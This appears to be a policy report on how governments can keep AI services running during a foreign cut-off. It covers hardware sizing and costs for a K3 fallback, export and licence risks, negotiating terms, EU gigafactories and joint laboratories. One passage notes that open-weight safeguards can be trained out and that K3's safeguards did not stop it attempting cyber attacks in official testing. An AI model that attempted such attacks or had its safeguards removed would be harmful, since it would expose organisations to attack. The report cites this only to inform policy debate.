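Moonshot publishes K3 with most weights stored in 4 bits, or half a byte. The minimum memory is therefore

2.8 trillion weights × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

A server with eight H200s, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, has 1,128 gigabytes in total. That is too little for K3, which needs two such servers, or 2,256 gigabytes. The actual files are about 11 per cent bigger than their calculated size because the format also stores scaling factors and keeps some parts of the model at higher precision.

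Two servers running K3 have little memory left for users' requests. In the Hugging Face user's test, the weights took up 103 gigabytes on each chip, leaving working memory for about 309,000 tokens in total. K3 can in principle read a million tokens at once, but this set-up could not hold a document that long. With 54 people sending requests simultaneously, each would have had space for about 5,700 tokens, or a dozen pages.

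The two servers were also slow. They produced about 17 tokens a second when handling a single request. With 54 simultaneous requests, they produced 147 tokens a second in total, and a typical answer of 512 tokens took a minute. Newer chips should be faster, since the H200 has no built-in support for K3's number format.

The software's developers list the smallest set-up for each kind of chip in SGLang's *Kimi K3*.

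| Chip | Servers | Chips in total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 1 | 8 |
| AMD MI355X | 1 | 8 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2 | 16 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2 | 16 |
| Nvidia H100 | 4 | 32 |
| Huawei Ascend A3 | 4 | 32 |

vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) likewise recommends eight B300s or eight MI355Xs as the simplest choice. SGLang's developers have fully checked only two of their B300 configurations, so a buyer of any other chip should expect some of the trouble that the Hugging Face user had. A state that fears a halt to American chip exports may be interested in the Huawei option, though it would then depend on China for both the model and the chips.

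Moonshot recommends using 64 or more chips, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. That figure is for serving many users efficiently, and a ministry may need close to that number of chips.

### Sizing it for a ministry

The number of servers depends on how many requests are in progress at the busiest time:

requests in progress = requests per second × seconds per request

Suppose a ministry has 10,000 staff, and in the busiest hour 30 per cent of them send the model ten requests each. That makes 30,000 requests, or 8.3 a second. If each request takes 60 seconds, about 500 are in progress at once. In SGLang's tests, a server with eight B300s handled between 60 and 101 requests at a time, depending on the settings. At the lower figure, the ministry needs nine servers, plus one spare in case of a breakdown.

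Renting a B300 chip cost $7.19 an hour in late November, according to an index cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that rate, renting an eight-chip server for a year would cost about $500,000.

| Who keeps access during a cut-off | Requests in progress at the peak | Servers, including one spare | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
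| All 10,000 staff | 500 | 10 | $5.0 million |
| 3,000 staff in priority teams | 150 | 4 | $2.0 million |
| 1,000 staff in essential services | 50 | 2 | $1.0 million |

The staff figures are assumptions, and the ministry should replace them with figures from its records of how people use the main model. The time per request matters most. K3 always reasons before it answers, and if it needs three minutes instead of one, the ministry needs three times as many working servers. The ministry can shorten that time by having the model reason less, with some loss of quality.

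Deciding in advance who keeps access saves more money than any technical choice. The ministry could also reserve K3 for the hardest work and give most staff a smaller model such as Beam. Beam would fit on one server even with its weights stored at twice the precision of K3's. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic computing for fallback models would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for a whole government and its critical infrastructure.

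The ministry can use the spare capacity for other work between emergencies, but only if it can clear that work off the machines quickly. It should also either own the servers or rent them from a company that the producer state can't order to cut off service.

### Adapting the model, and the countries that already have

A fallback rarely works well with instructions written for another model. K3, for example, is designed to receive its earlier reasoning with each new message, but a program written for a different model may discard that reasoning. The operator has to change such details, connect its fault records to the fallback and possibly fine-tune the model. It can test the changes cheaply before buying hardware, because several companies sell access to K3 for $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, according to Willison.

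Many governments have already adapted open-weight models on a national scale. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of the CNAS index, analysed the 50 language-model projects in that index as of January 2026. Forty disclosed how they made their models. Of these, 17 trained from scratch, 19 adapted an existing open-weight model and 4 did both. The 23 projects that adapted a model named 36 base models in total, since some used more than one.

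| Model family | Developer | Times used | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta, United States | 14 | 39% |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral, France | 7 | 19% |
| Gemma | Google, United States | 6 | 17% |
| Qwen | Alibaba, China | 5 | 14% |

Most of the rest were Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. Llama still ranked first in CNAS's August update, with Mistral and Gemma tied for second. By then Qwen had spread to projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates.

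Singapore's SEA-LION, which the government launched in late 2023 to serve the languages of Southeast Asia, was the only project in the index to use Alibaba's Qwen before 2025. In September 2025, G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, which they built on Qwen 2.5. A few months earlier, the United Arab Emirates had announced Stargate UAE, a large data-centre project with American partners. The country's best-known reasoning model was therefore built on Chinese weights, while the national strategy relies on American chips.

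Both countries rely on a foreign developer for each improvement in the underlying model, and the choice of open models may be narrowing. Meta's head of AI has said its newer Muse Spark model is unsuitable for open release in its current form, and Consensus Drift reports signs that Alibaba is also becoming more closed. A country that adapts foreign weights should therefore keep its training data and test questions in a form it can reuse with another model. These usually take the most local effort to produce, and they remain useful after the underlying model goes out of date.

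### Running both systems and rehearsing the switch

Once the fallback works, the operator should send it the same questions as the main model and compare the answers to see where the fallback is weaker. Fault diagnosis produces about 40 cases a day, so a month gives about 1,200 comparisons. Engineers would act on the main model's answer at first, and later let the fallback handle a small share of real cases so that staff stay used to it. A ministry with far more requests could compare a random sample.

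The operator has to disconnect the main model to test whether the switch to the fallback works, because comparing the two models' answers doesn't show this. Ideally, most of the staff won't know in advance. The operator should also disconnect the fallback from the internet, to find out whether its software needs to download a file or check a licence. Someone other than the engineer who built the system should run the test from the written instructions. Testing every few months is reasonable, with an extra test after any major change to either model.

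The operator should set a pass mark beforehand. For fault diagnosis, it might require the fallback to be working within an hour, which is as long as the grid can cope without either model, and to provide at least 70 per cent of the main model's benefit. K3 took 13 minutes to start from cold in the Hugging Face user's test, so the machines should easily meet that deadline. A delay is more likely to happen because nobody is on duty or nobody knows who may order the switch.

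A rehearsal can be cheap. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran K3 on 32 rented H100s for $64 an hour, and the model was answering questions 11 minutes after the software started. At that price, an eight-hour exercise would cost $512. A ministry that hasn't yet bought servers could use one to find out how many it needs, but it might not be able to rent the same chips in a crisis, when others would want them too.

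### What could stop new models from coming

A fallback built on stored weights can't suddenly disappear, but it becomes outdated. It stays useful only if someone periodically releases a better open-weight model, and several developments in 2026 put that in doubt.

#### Beijing could restrict publication

By early July 2026, Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). On 17 July, Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference that the world must encourage open source. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) warns against reading the speech as a promise, because Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster concluded in August that China had not decided how to balance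 open source against security and control.

The clearest sign since then came in October, when Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, which explained that foreigners could still use Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps, but that the controls would cover transferring a model or installing it on foreign servers. The account also announced that DeepSeek and the Chinese developer MiniMax had completed a registration process for publishing models and licensing them abroad.

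This suggests that Beijing wants to supervise the publication of model weights rather than end it. But a fallback needs downloadable weights, and the proposal would make their release subject to approval. Foreigners would still have access to hosted models, which a government can switch off.

#### Washington could restrict Chinese models

American officials have considered discouraging the use of Chinese models without banning them, for example by limiting government purchases or issuing security warnings. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing an Axios article, reports that the Commerce Department had also considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist.

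None of this had led to a ban by mid-October, according to Zhou, but Congress was considering two narrower measures. One bill would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models, or software that relies on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would apply a similar rule to the Pentagon and extend it to "derivative models", which include fine-tuned versions of Chinese ones. The section's list of developers includes Alibaba, so it would apparently cover K2 Think.

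Neither measure would forbid a foreign ministry from running K3 on its own servers, but they could affect it indirectly. A software company that also sells to the Pentagon may refuse to support a Chinese model, and an ally that shares military systems with the United States may have to keep Chinese models out of those systems. A country facing either problem should also store an American or European open-weight model.

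#### Licences could tighten

Moonshot has already tightened its licence terms once, as Willison's comparison of K2 and K3 shows. The licence for K2, released a year before K3, required only that very large commercial services display the model's name. K3's licence requires any business that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have revenue of more than $20 million a year. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, points out that this covers almost every cloud company.

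A ministry that runs K3 on its own machines for its own staff doesn't appear to need an agreement with Moonshot. If it pays a cloud company to run the model, that company may have to negotiate with Moonshot first. A state-owned computing centre that charges other agencies for access could also have to negotiate. Lawyers should settle this before an emergency, and the operator should keep proof of which licence came with its copy.

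#### Chip limits could slow the developers

Chinese developers have relied on American chips in data centres outside China, which the new American chip rule aims to restrict. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times. Kimi K4 would then not appear until mid-2027, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

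Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November. It then aimed for the end of the year, but the chip rule could delay the release until 2027. One source partly blamed the delay on better American defences against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Zhou reports Anthropic's claim that its latest defences cut the reasoning outsiders can extract by 90 to 99 per cent. In late November Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which has only 750 billion weights but, the company says, matches much larger models. Developers may therefore be able to partly make up for fewer chips with better designs.

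Longer gaps between open-weight releases would make a fallback much weaker just before each new release. Suppose each open-weight model is three months behind the closed leaders when it comes out. With a new one every six months, the lag never exceeds nine months, and the fallback can handle tasks at least a sixth as long as the leaders can. With a new one every twelve months, the lag reaches fifteen months, and at METR's rate of progress the fallback could then handle tasks only an eighteenth as long. For long programming jobs, it might stop being worth its cost towards the end of each twelve-month gap.

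### The dispute over open weights

Woodward and Rogoyski describe a public dispute in July 2026 prompted by reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July the Little Tech Association wrote to the White House science director and the commerce secretary on behalf of 179 founders and companies, including the start-up investor Y Combinator. It argued that safeguards should depend on what a model can do, who uses it and how, rather than on whether its weights are public. It accepted stricter rules for models that a company in an adversary country controls or operates remotely, but not for public weights that run domestically without foreign control, which is how a dependent state would use them.

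Two days later, a group including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Mistral argued in a joint statement on security that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability to detect and simulate attacks. They also said that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect. The June cut-off gives the second argument some support, since everyone lost the same two models at once.

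OpenAI and Anthropic didn't sign the statement as first published, and argued the opposite in Washington that week. The main argument for restriction is that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). When officials decided that Fable 5 was dangerous, Anthropic could withdraw it within hours and add a filter before bringing it back, but Moonshot could not do that with K3. Anyone who has the weights can also train the safeguards out, though the British and American testers didn't need to, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

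Both sides had money at stake, so their arguments need to be judged on the evidence. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to cheaper ones.

The Little Tech Association's best reply to the safety argument was that most people will use the largest open models through cloud companies, which can check customers, keep logs and limit use. This is partly right, since few people own eight B300s. But a criminal gang could afford Hyperstack's price of $64 an hour, so the protection depends on how well rental companies make their checks, and it doesn't apply to hostile states that have their own chips.

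K3 did not achieve the most serious result on any ExploitBench task, which suggests that publishing it added limited cyber risk. A future open model that matched the best closed ones could add more, and its publication would be just as permanent. The evidence therefore supports testing a model thoroughly before anyone publishes its weights more than it supports banning its use afterwards. A ban would take the model away from hospitals and electricity companies that obey the law, while attackers kept their copies.

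## Negotiating access and pooling with other countries

A fallback keeps essential services running, but it doesn't restore access to the best models. For that, a state has to reach an agreement with a country that produces them. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of Britain, which has strong researchers, its own AI testing institute and £2 billion set aside to expand public computing. British users still lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026, along with everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic.

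A state with a decent substitute for foreign models has less to lose by refusing bad terms, so it makes sense to prepare one before negotiating.

### What a dependent state can offer

Most middle powers have something that American AI companies or the US government want. The timings below are rough judgements of how soon losing it would affect the United States.

| Asset | Who has it | When withholding it would hurt | Main weakness |
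|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | Netherlands, Japan | Months or years | Factories keep the machines they have |
| Chips and memory | Taiwan, South Korea | Weeks or months | Both rely on American military protection |
| Energy and sites | Gulf states, Kenya | The same day, for data centres already running | Companies can build the next one elsewhere |
| Capital | Gulf states | At the next funding round | Other investors may replace it |
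| Customers | European Union, India, Japan | As contracts end | Local firms lose good tools |
| Minerals | Australia, Chile | Months, once stocks run down | Other countries can open mines |
| Data | Countries with large health records | Slowly | Nobody can take back data already shared |

The US government can end API access within hours, while most of the assets other countries could use as leverage take much longer to have an effect. The Dutch government could stop ASML from shipping lithography machines, but ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in California, so the US government could retaliate against the same company. A host government could cut the power to an American data centre immediately, but it would probably never attract another one.

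These assets are therefore more useful in a continuing exchange than as threats. Money already spent gives an investor little influence, so a state that invests in American AI should pay in instalments and make each one depend on continued access.

Some states also rule out the concession that Washington wants most. American officials have long objected to the European Union's technology rules, but a Commission spokesperson told Axios in July 2026 that the bloc's legislation was "not up for negotiation". The EU has good reasons for that position, but it leaves the bloc with less to offer in return for what it wants.

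### What to ask for

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend asking for the kind of assurances that states already seek for energy and defence supplies. These include published criteria for restrictions, prior consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies if supply stops. A state might also ask for a notice period, a copy of the model weights held in escrow, a copy that runs inside the country, or early access for its cyber defenders.

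#### Notice periods

The electricity operator can estimate what notice is worth. A 2 per cent yearly chance of permanently losing its model costs it €9 million a year on average, assuming a replacement takes 90 days. Sixty days' notice would leave it without a model for only 30 days and reduce the expected loss to €3 million. The notice is worth €6 million a year if the producer state is certain to honour it. If the state is only 50 per cent likely to do so, the notice is worth €3 million a year, less than half of what a fallback that preserves 70 per cent of the function could save.

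The promise has to come from the producer state's government, because a company that agrees to give 60 days' notice will still obey a government order that takes effect in 90 minutes.

#### Weights in escrow

Under an escrow agreement, the developer would deposit an encrypted copy of the weights, and the software that runs them, with a third party. The third party would release them after an agreed event, such as the developer's insolvency or a cut-off lasting more than a week. To prevent theft, the parties could split the decryption key among the developer, the customer's government and the third party so that any two could open the copy.

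Depositing a copy of the model with a third party works only if the copy is already outside the producer state with an export licence, and if the third party is not subject to that state's orders. The customer also needs enough hardware to run the model, and the developer has to deposit each new version.

Washington would probably refuse to release the weights of its newest models, because it may fear that they are dangerous. It might agree to release the weights of a model that is six months old. But the best open-weight models are about that far behind the leaders, so the customer might gain little that it couldn't download for free.

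#### Local copies and early access

A disconnected installation gives more protection than escrow because the model is already running in the customer's building. The customer should ask for a licence that doesn't need renewing over the network and for a promise from the US government that existing installations may keep running.

Early access for defenders is probably the easiest term to obtain, because the producer state benefits too. If a European team uses a new American model to find a flaw in widely used software, American users also get the fix.

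| Term | The closest a state is publicly known to have come |
|---|---|
| Notice before a cut-off | No known case |
| Exemption from controls | The diffusion rule offered 18 allies easier access to chips, but Washington rescinded it |
| Weights in escrow | No known case |
| Locally run copy | Commercial installations, without a known American promise to let them keep running |
| Early access for defenders | The EU had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber by July 2026 and was seeking Mythos |

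Governments may have secret agreements, so the table could understate what they have obtained.

### What the Emirates' money bought

The United Arab Emirates has probably offered more than any other dependent state. In May 2025 it agreed a partnership with Washington that included plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it had to accept American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. It also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it was getting at home. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, the Emirati technology group, to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

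The Emirates therefore obtained chips, but they don't seem to have a guarantee of access to models. Joshi writes that their investments are a form of "geopolitical insurance" that secures reliable access to frontier AI. Her essay appeared on 17 June 2026, five days after Anthropic switched off its two newest models for everyone, including the Emirates. Soon afterwards an Emirati minister, Omran Sharaf, told Axios that trusted partners should be "included in the process" of setting controls instead of having controls imposed on them. His request suggests that the investments had not insured the Emirates against a cut-off.

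Hosting data centres also brings a physical risk. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) reports that Iranian strikes disabled two of Amazon's three data centres in the Emirates and disrupted banks and payments. Emirati rules on keeping data in the country had limited the use of backups abroad. A state that negotiates for local hosting should also arrange an encrypted backup in a friendly country.

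#### The supercomputer in India

India and the Emirates formalised an agreement in May 2026 that divides control of a supercomputer among three countries. G42 and an Abu Dhabi university are to build it with the American chip company Cerebras. Its planned capacity is 8 exaflops, or 8 × 10^18 operations a second, which is at most about the theoretical peak of 8,000 Nvidia H200s. At the speeds H200s reach in practice, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about a year.

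India's rules will govern the data, which must stay in the country. But Joshi cites reports that G42 plans to build, own and operate computing facilities for governments, starting with India's. If so, G42 could shut down the Indian facility, and the US government could block new chips for it. India still gets more computing without paying for all of it, and it can refuse to let its data leave. It should also ask for the right to buy the facility and run it with Indian staff if G42 withdraws.

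### Pax Silica and the American AI Exports Program

The United States has two programmes through which allies might get better terms. One, Pax Silica, is a declaration on minerals, energy, chips and frontier models by the United States and countries that contribute to the AI supply chain. Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, calls it a pledge to coordinate policies. Its members promise only to "endeavor to provide" trusted partners with the full range of AI technology. The EU and several European governments joined in late June 2026, while Fable 5 was still offline, so membership did not depend on regaining access to it.

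The American AI Exports Program is closer to an ordinary sales programme. Groups of companies assemble packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications, and the Commerce Department chooses which to support. Applications opened in April 2026. *The Sovereignty Trap and Other Lessons* (Kennedy, Botting and Kucik, 2026) summarises a private meeting of officials and companies in Washington that June. Participants said that the chosen groups would get faster export licences, help with financing and direct support for sales, and that companies from allied countries could supply parts of a package. A government with unusual needs could also ask Washington to find it a suitable American supplier.

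Chavez found important gaps in the American offer in February 2026. Washington had not guaranteed uninterrupted access, the right to move to another supplier, or the right to use Chinese models alongside American ones. Several American companies had told the Commerce Department that the risk of interruption needed attention, presumably because customers kept asking about it. The June order later showed that this concern was justified. CNAS suggests that the programme could pay part of the extra cost of confidential computing and include open-weight models.

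Chavez thinks Pax Silica could give allies more influence than the exports programme, because it treats them as producers and Washington would depend on them too. This is plausible for the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea. A country that only buys AI has little to contribute to the supply chain, so it should concentrate on the contract and ask for written limits on when Washington may suspend service.

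### Allied access to Mythos

Anthropic said it would extend Project Glasswing, which gives cyber defenders access to Mythos, to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Axios reported in early July 2026 that this work was continuing after the Commerce Department lifted its controls. The European Commission was still negotiating for access then, and an EU delegation was in Washington to agree the scope and frequency of a future technology dialogue.

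Access through Glasswing is useful but easy to withdraw. Participants use a model on somebody else's machines, and both Anthropic and the Commerce Department can end the arrangement. An allied government should ask for its cyber agency to stay connected during a general suspension, as Woodward and Rogoyski propose. The agency can give Anthropic a short list of named users in advance, so that the company doesn't have to check their nationality in a hurry.

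### What satellite navigation shows about promises

Europe faced a similar choice over the Global Positioning System (GPS), which the US military built and controls. Until May 2000, the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, so that positions could be wrong by about 100 metres. In 2007 it decided to buy new satellites without this capability, and it has since kept its promise to provide the civilian signal free of charge.

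The European Union built its own system, Galileo, anyway, because European governments wanted civilian control, an encrypted service for their police and armed forces, and work for their space companies. In 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, warned NATO ministers that Galileo's planned signals would overlap with new American military ones. Under a 2004 settlement, the EU changed its signals so that the United States could jam Galileo in a war zone without jamming its own forces, and both sides agreed to make their civilian signals work together. Europe could negotiate those terms because it had a credible plan to build an alternative.

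The European Commission proposed the alternative, Galileo, in 1999 and planned to have it working by 2008. It expected the system to cost a little over €3 billion, with private companies paying two-thirds of deployment costs. The companies couldn't agree on who would bear the risks, and in 2007 the EU took over the whole cost. The first services began in December 2016, and by 2020 the EU had spent around €10 billion.

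Europe's Galileo satellite navigation system failed for about a week in July 2019, but most people didn't notice because their receivers also used GPS. Two independent systems protected users better than either a promise of access to a foreign system or ownership of a domestic one would have alone. This supports buying the best foreign model and keeping a fallback.

Promises of access are less reliable for AI than for satellite navigation. GPS satellites broadcast to everyone below them without identifying users, so it is hard to cut off one country without affecting its neighbours. An AI supplier can identify individual accounts and close them. Each additional AI user also takes up chips that somebody else may want, whereas an additional GPS user takes up no capacity.

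But Galileo is also a poor precedent for building AI models. It started eight years late and was still useful, because satellites don't go out of date quickly. At the rate of progress METR has measured, an AI model that arrives eight months late can handle tasks only about a fifth as long as those the leading models can handle. Europe also had no good free substitute for GPS in 1999, whereas a government today can download an open-weight model for free.

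### The EU's gigafactories

The EU's plan to share the cost of AI computing is the best-funded current pooling scheme. Governments will pay part of the cost of AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training and running AI models, and get computing time in return. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and European states already buy supercomputers together, is organising the plan.

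An early EU plan was for up to five AI gigafactories, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances ambitious gigafactory programme for AI leadership*. The Commission later raised this to seven. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that four would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. Woodward and Rogoyski report that one American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has about 550,000.

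#### Who pays

*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) allows the EU to pay up to 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment and requires one or more states to contribute at least as much. The companies that build the site pay the rest, including running costs. Governments get computing time in proportion to what they pay.

El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) gives the EU's maximum contribution as €500 million or €1 billion per site, depending on the category. If the lower limit applies to the four smaller sites and the higher limit to the other three, the EU would contribute at most €5 billion in total.

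| | Four smaller sites | Three larger sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, at 17% | €2.0 billion | €3.0 billion | €5.0 billion |
| States, at 17% | €2.0 billion | €3.0 billion | €5.0 billion |
| Companies, at 66% | €7.8 billion | €11.6 billion | €19.4 billion |
| Computing equipment | €11.8 billion | €17.6 billion | €29.4 billion |

This matches the advertised €30 billion, but most of the money is uncertain. According to Open Future, the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, a fifth of its share. Most of the rest depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which member states were still negotiating in November. The plan relies on companies for about two-thirds of the investment, as the original plan for Galileo did.

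#### Where the plan stands

EuroHPC JU had hoped to invite bids for AI gigafactories in February 2026, but did so on 30 July, with a deadline of 12 November. By 22 October it had received no bids and had postponed the deadline to 3 December, as Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported. The absence of bids was weak evidence of a lack of interest, since bidders often wait until the last few days.

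The later delays are more worrying. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) postponed the deadline for one of its two categories to 4 February 2027 because some states had not finished budgeting for their share. El Derecho reported on 30 November that bidders in the other category had until 30 December.

EU leaders held their first meeting devoted to AI in Dublin on 13 November. That morning, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* that the dispute over the next budget was holding up the gigafactories. Stanciuc added that delays and funding problems had been accumulating for months, although the Commission had promised to mobilise €200 billion through its InvestAI programme, including €20 billion for gigafactories.

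The organisers still expect to choose the winners in early 2027. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) allows 18 months after that for the sites to begin operating, so the first ones should open in the second half of 2028 if nothing else slips. An electricity operator worried about a cut-off next year can't count on them.

#### Who decides and who may use the sites

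Under the regulation, independent experts first assess the bids. The Commission and a qualified majority of EU states must then approve the choice of sites. A qualified majority is at least 55 per cent of the states taking part, with at least 65 per cent of their combined population. The Commission can therefore block a choice, but no single state can.

Once a site is running, its private owners manage it, but the Commission and the states that helped pay for it must approve any sale of the site, any move of critical equipment out of the EU, and any access for foreign organisations that might threaten EU security. These vetoes are well chosen because they protect control of the site without letting governments interfere in its daily work.

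The EU's share of the computing time is free for public bodies and for smaller companies' innovation projects. Projects that build open frontier models can also win access to it through a competition. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 17 per cent share is 17,000 chips. If those chips were only as fast as H200s, they could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 170 days, but the run would use the EU's entire share for that time.

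The chips will still be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, and El Derecho links these letters to a recent EU-US trade agreement. The letters may help with deliveries, but they don't stop the US government from imposing a licence requirement. Gigafactories would let Europe decide who uses the computing power, but it would still depend on the United States for replacement chips.

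### A joint laboratory of middle powers

A gigafactory provides computing power, but somebody still has to train a model on it. Europe has funded some joint work on models. OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 European research bodies and companies, started in 2025 with €37.4 million to build open models for European languages. That is far less than the $740 million one large model might cost.

Several researchers and politicians have proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Chatham House wants Britain to fund open-source AI with European and Commonwealth partners. As far as is publicly known, no group of middle powers has given a joint frontier laboratory both a budget and a voting rule.

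| Scheme | Who pays | Who hosts | Who may use it | Who can block a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | EU, host states and companies; most public money not yet secured | States whose sites win | Funders in proportion to payment, and private customers | The Commission, or enough states |
| UAE–India supercomputer | Emirati investors | India | Users under India's rules | Probably G42 and India, with Washington controlling new chips |
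| CERN | Members, roughly in proportion to national income | Switzerland and France | Scientists from many countries | Usually a majority, with one vote per member |
| Joint frontier laboratory | Not agreed | Not agreed | Not agreed | Not agreed |

Models are well suited to pooling because every member can have a copy. If ten countries split the cost of developing three large models equally, each would pay between $220 million and $1.2 billion, depending on how fast training costs grow. Each could then run the finished models on its own machines.

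Sharing the computers that run a fallback saves much less. An American order would probably affect all the members on the same day, so they would all need the computers at once. Neighbours can still save money by testing models and maintaining software together.

#### Votes and vetoes

Giving every member a veto can paralyse a laboratory even when most members agree most of the time. If each of ten members independently has a 90 per cent chance of approving a proposal, the chance that all ten approve is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. If eight votes are enough, the chance of approval rises to about 93 per cent.

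The members should therefore keep vetoes only for a few decisions that they couldn't reverse, such as publishing the weights or admitting a new country. Scientists should be able to choose data and buy chips without every government's approval, because nobody could train a frontier model if each change of method had to wait for a ministerial meeting.

The host country's power also needs limits, or the other members will depend on it as they would on any other producer state. The simplest protection is to give every paying member the finished weights as soon as training ends. Spies would then have more places to steal the weights from, so members that can't protect a copy might have to leave theirs with a partner they trust.

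#### Common failures

Governments that share costs usually want a visible share of the work. Germany and Italy got Galileo's main control centres, and in 2007 Spain held out for a centre of its own. The EU's 19 existing AI factories, which are computing centres smaller than the planned gigafactories, are spread over 16 countries and cost €2.6 billion in total, according to EuroHPC JU. Spreading them out is a reasonable way to help local companies, but none of the sites is large enough to train a frontier model. The gigafactory programme could repeat the problem, since the plan is for its seven sites to be in at least seven states. The regulation reduces this risk by requiring any gigafactory split between locations to have at least one that reaches full size.

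Slow purchasing does more harm in AI than in most public projects. A joint laboratory could avoid some of the delay by renting existing computers for its first model and building its own later. The members should commit several years of funding at the start, so that one country's late budget doesn't stop everyone else.

A partner can also cut off access or supplies. Britain helped build Galileo, but after it left the EU it lost its place in the secure part of the programme. It considered building its own system but dropped the plan in 2020. Galileo relied partly on Russian rockets until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, then used American ones in 2024 because Europe's new rocket was late. The founding agreement of a joint laboratory should therefore let a departing member keep the weights it has paid for, and the laboratory should have a second source for anything it gets from a single partner.

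No other supplier of advanced chips could quickly replace Nvidia or TSMC. The laboratory's best protection may be to recruit member countries that the United States also needs. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea belonged, an American order to cut off the laboratory's chips would hurt three countries that supply the American chip industry. They could bargain together for chip licences before the laboratory starts its first training run.

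## Judging whether a national programme feeds an AI race

A joint laboratory of middle powers would be one more developer trying to build the most capable AI, as would a national laboratory with the same goal. Governments usually defend these projects as protection against being cut off from foreign models. Critics worry that the projects will also push other states to move faster and take less care.

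*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, describes racing as a willingness to give up some safety for a competitive advantage. A state can also give up scrutiny, for instance by exempting a developer from audits, or cooperation, by keeping test results from its allies. It is racing if it gives up any of the three because a rival might get ahead. The electricity operator would be racing if it installed an untested model for fault diagnosis because a neighbouring country had just installed one. It could move faster without racing by buying more servers to finish the same tests sooner.

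### How insurance can look like a bid for advantage

A state that arms itself for protection may frighten its neighbours into arming too, which leaves everyone less safe. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. In 1978 Robert Jervis argued that its severity depends on whether other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones and whether attacking is easier than defending.

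Outsiders can't easily tell whether a national AI programme is meant to protect essential services or to compete for the lead in AI. A government might buy 20,000 advanced chips to keep its hospitals and power grid running if it lost access to foreign models. The same chips could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about five months. A rival's intelligence service can estimate the number of chips from the data centre's power supply, but it can't see how the government plans to use them. If the rival believes that a small lead in AI could quickly become a large one, it has a reason to respond before it knows what the chips are for.

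Under its policy of "civil–military fusion", China expects private companies to help modernise its armed forces. In the Chatham House paper *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment…*, Bego (2026) explains that US officials therefore treat almost any Chinese technology as potentially military and cite the policy to justify export controls. Those controls have given China another reason to make its own chips. Bego expects other countries to face similar suspicion as their governments get closer to their own AI companies.

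A state can make its purpose clearer by how it arranges its chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips with very fast connections between them. A government that puts separate eight-chip servers in its ministries can run an open-weight model on them but would struggle to train a frontier model. Such a fallback should alarm other states less than a single large cluster, even if both have the same number of chips.

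### A model of a race between developers

The best-known mathematical account of how competition could erode safety comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has an ability, c, which falls at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

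score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions matter, because nobody else finishes.

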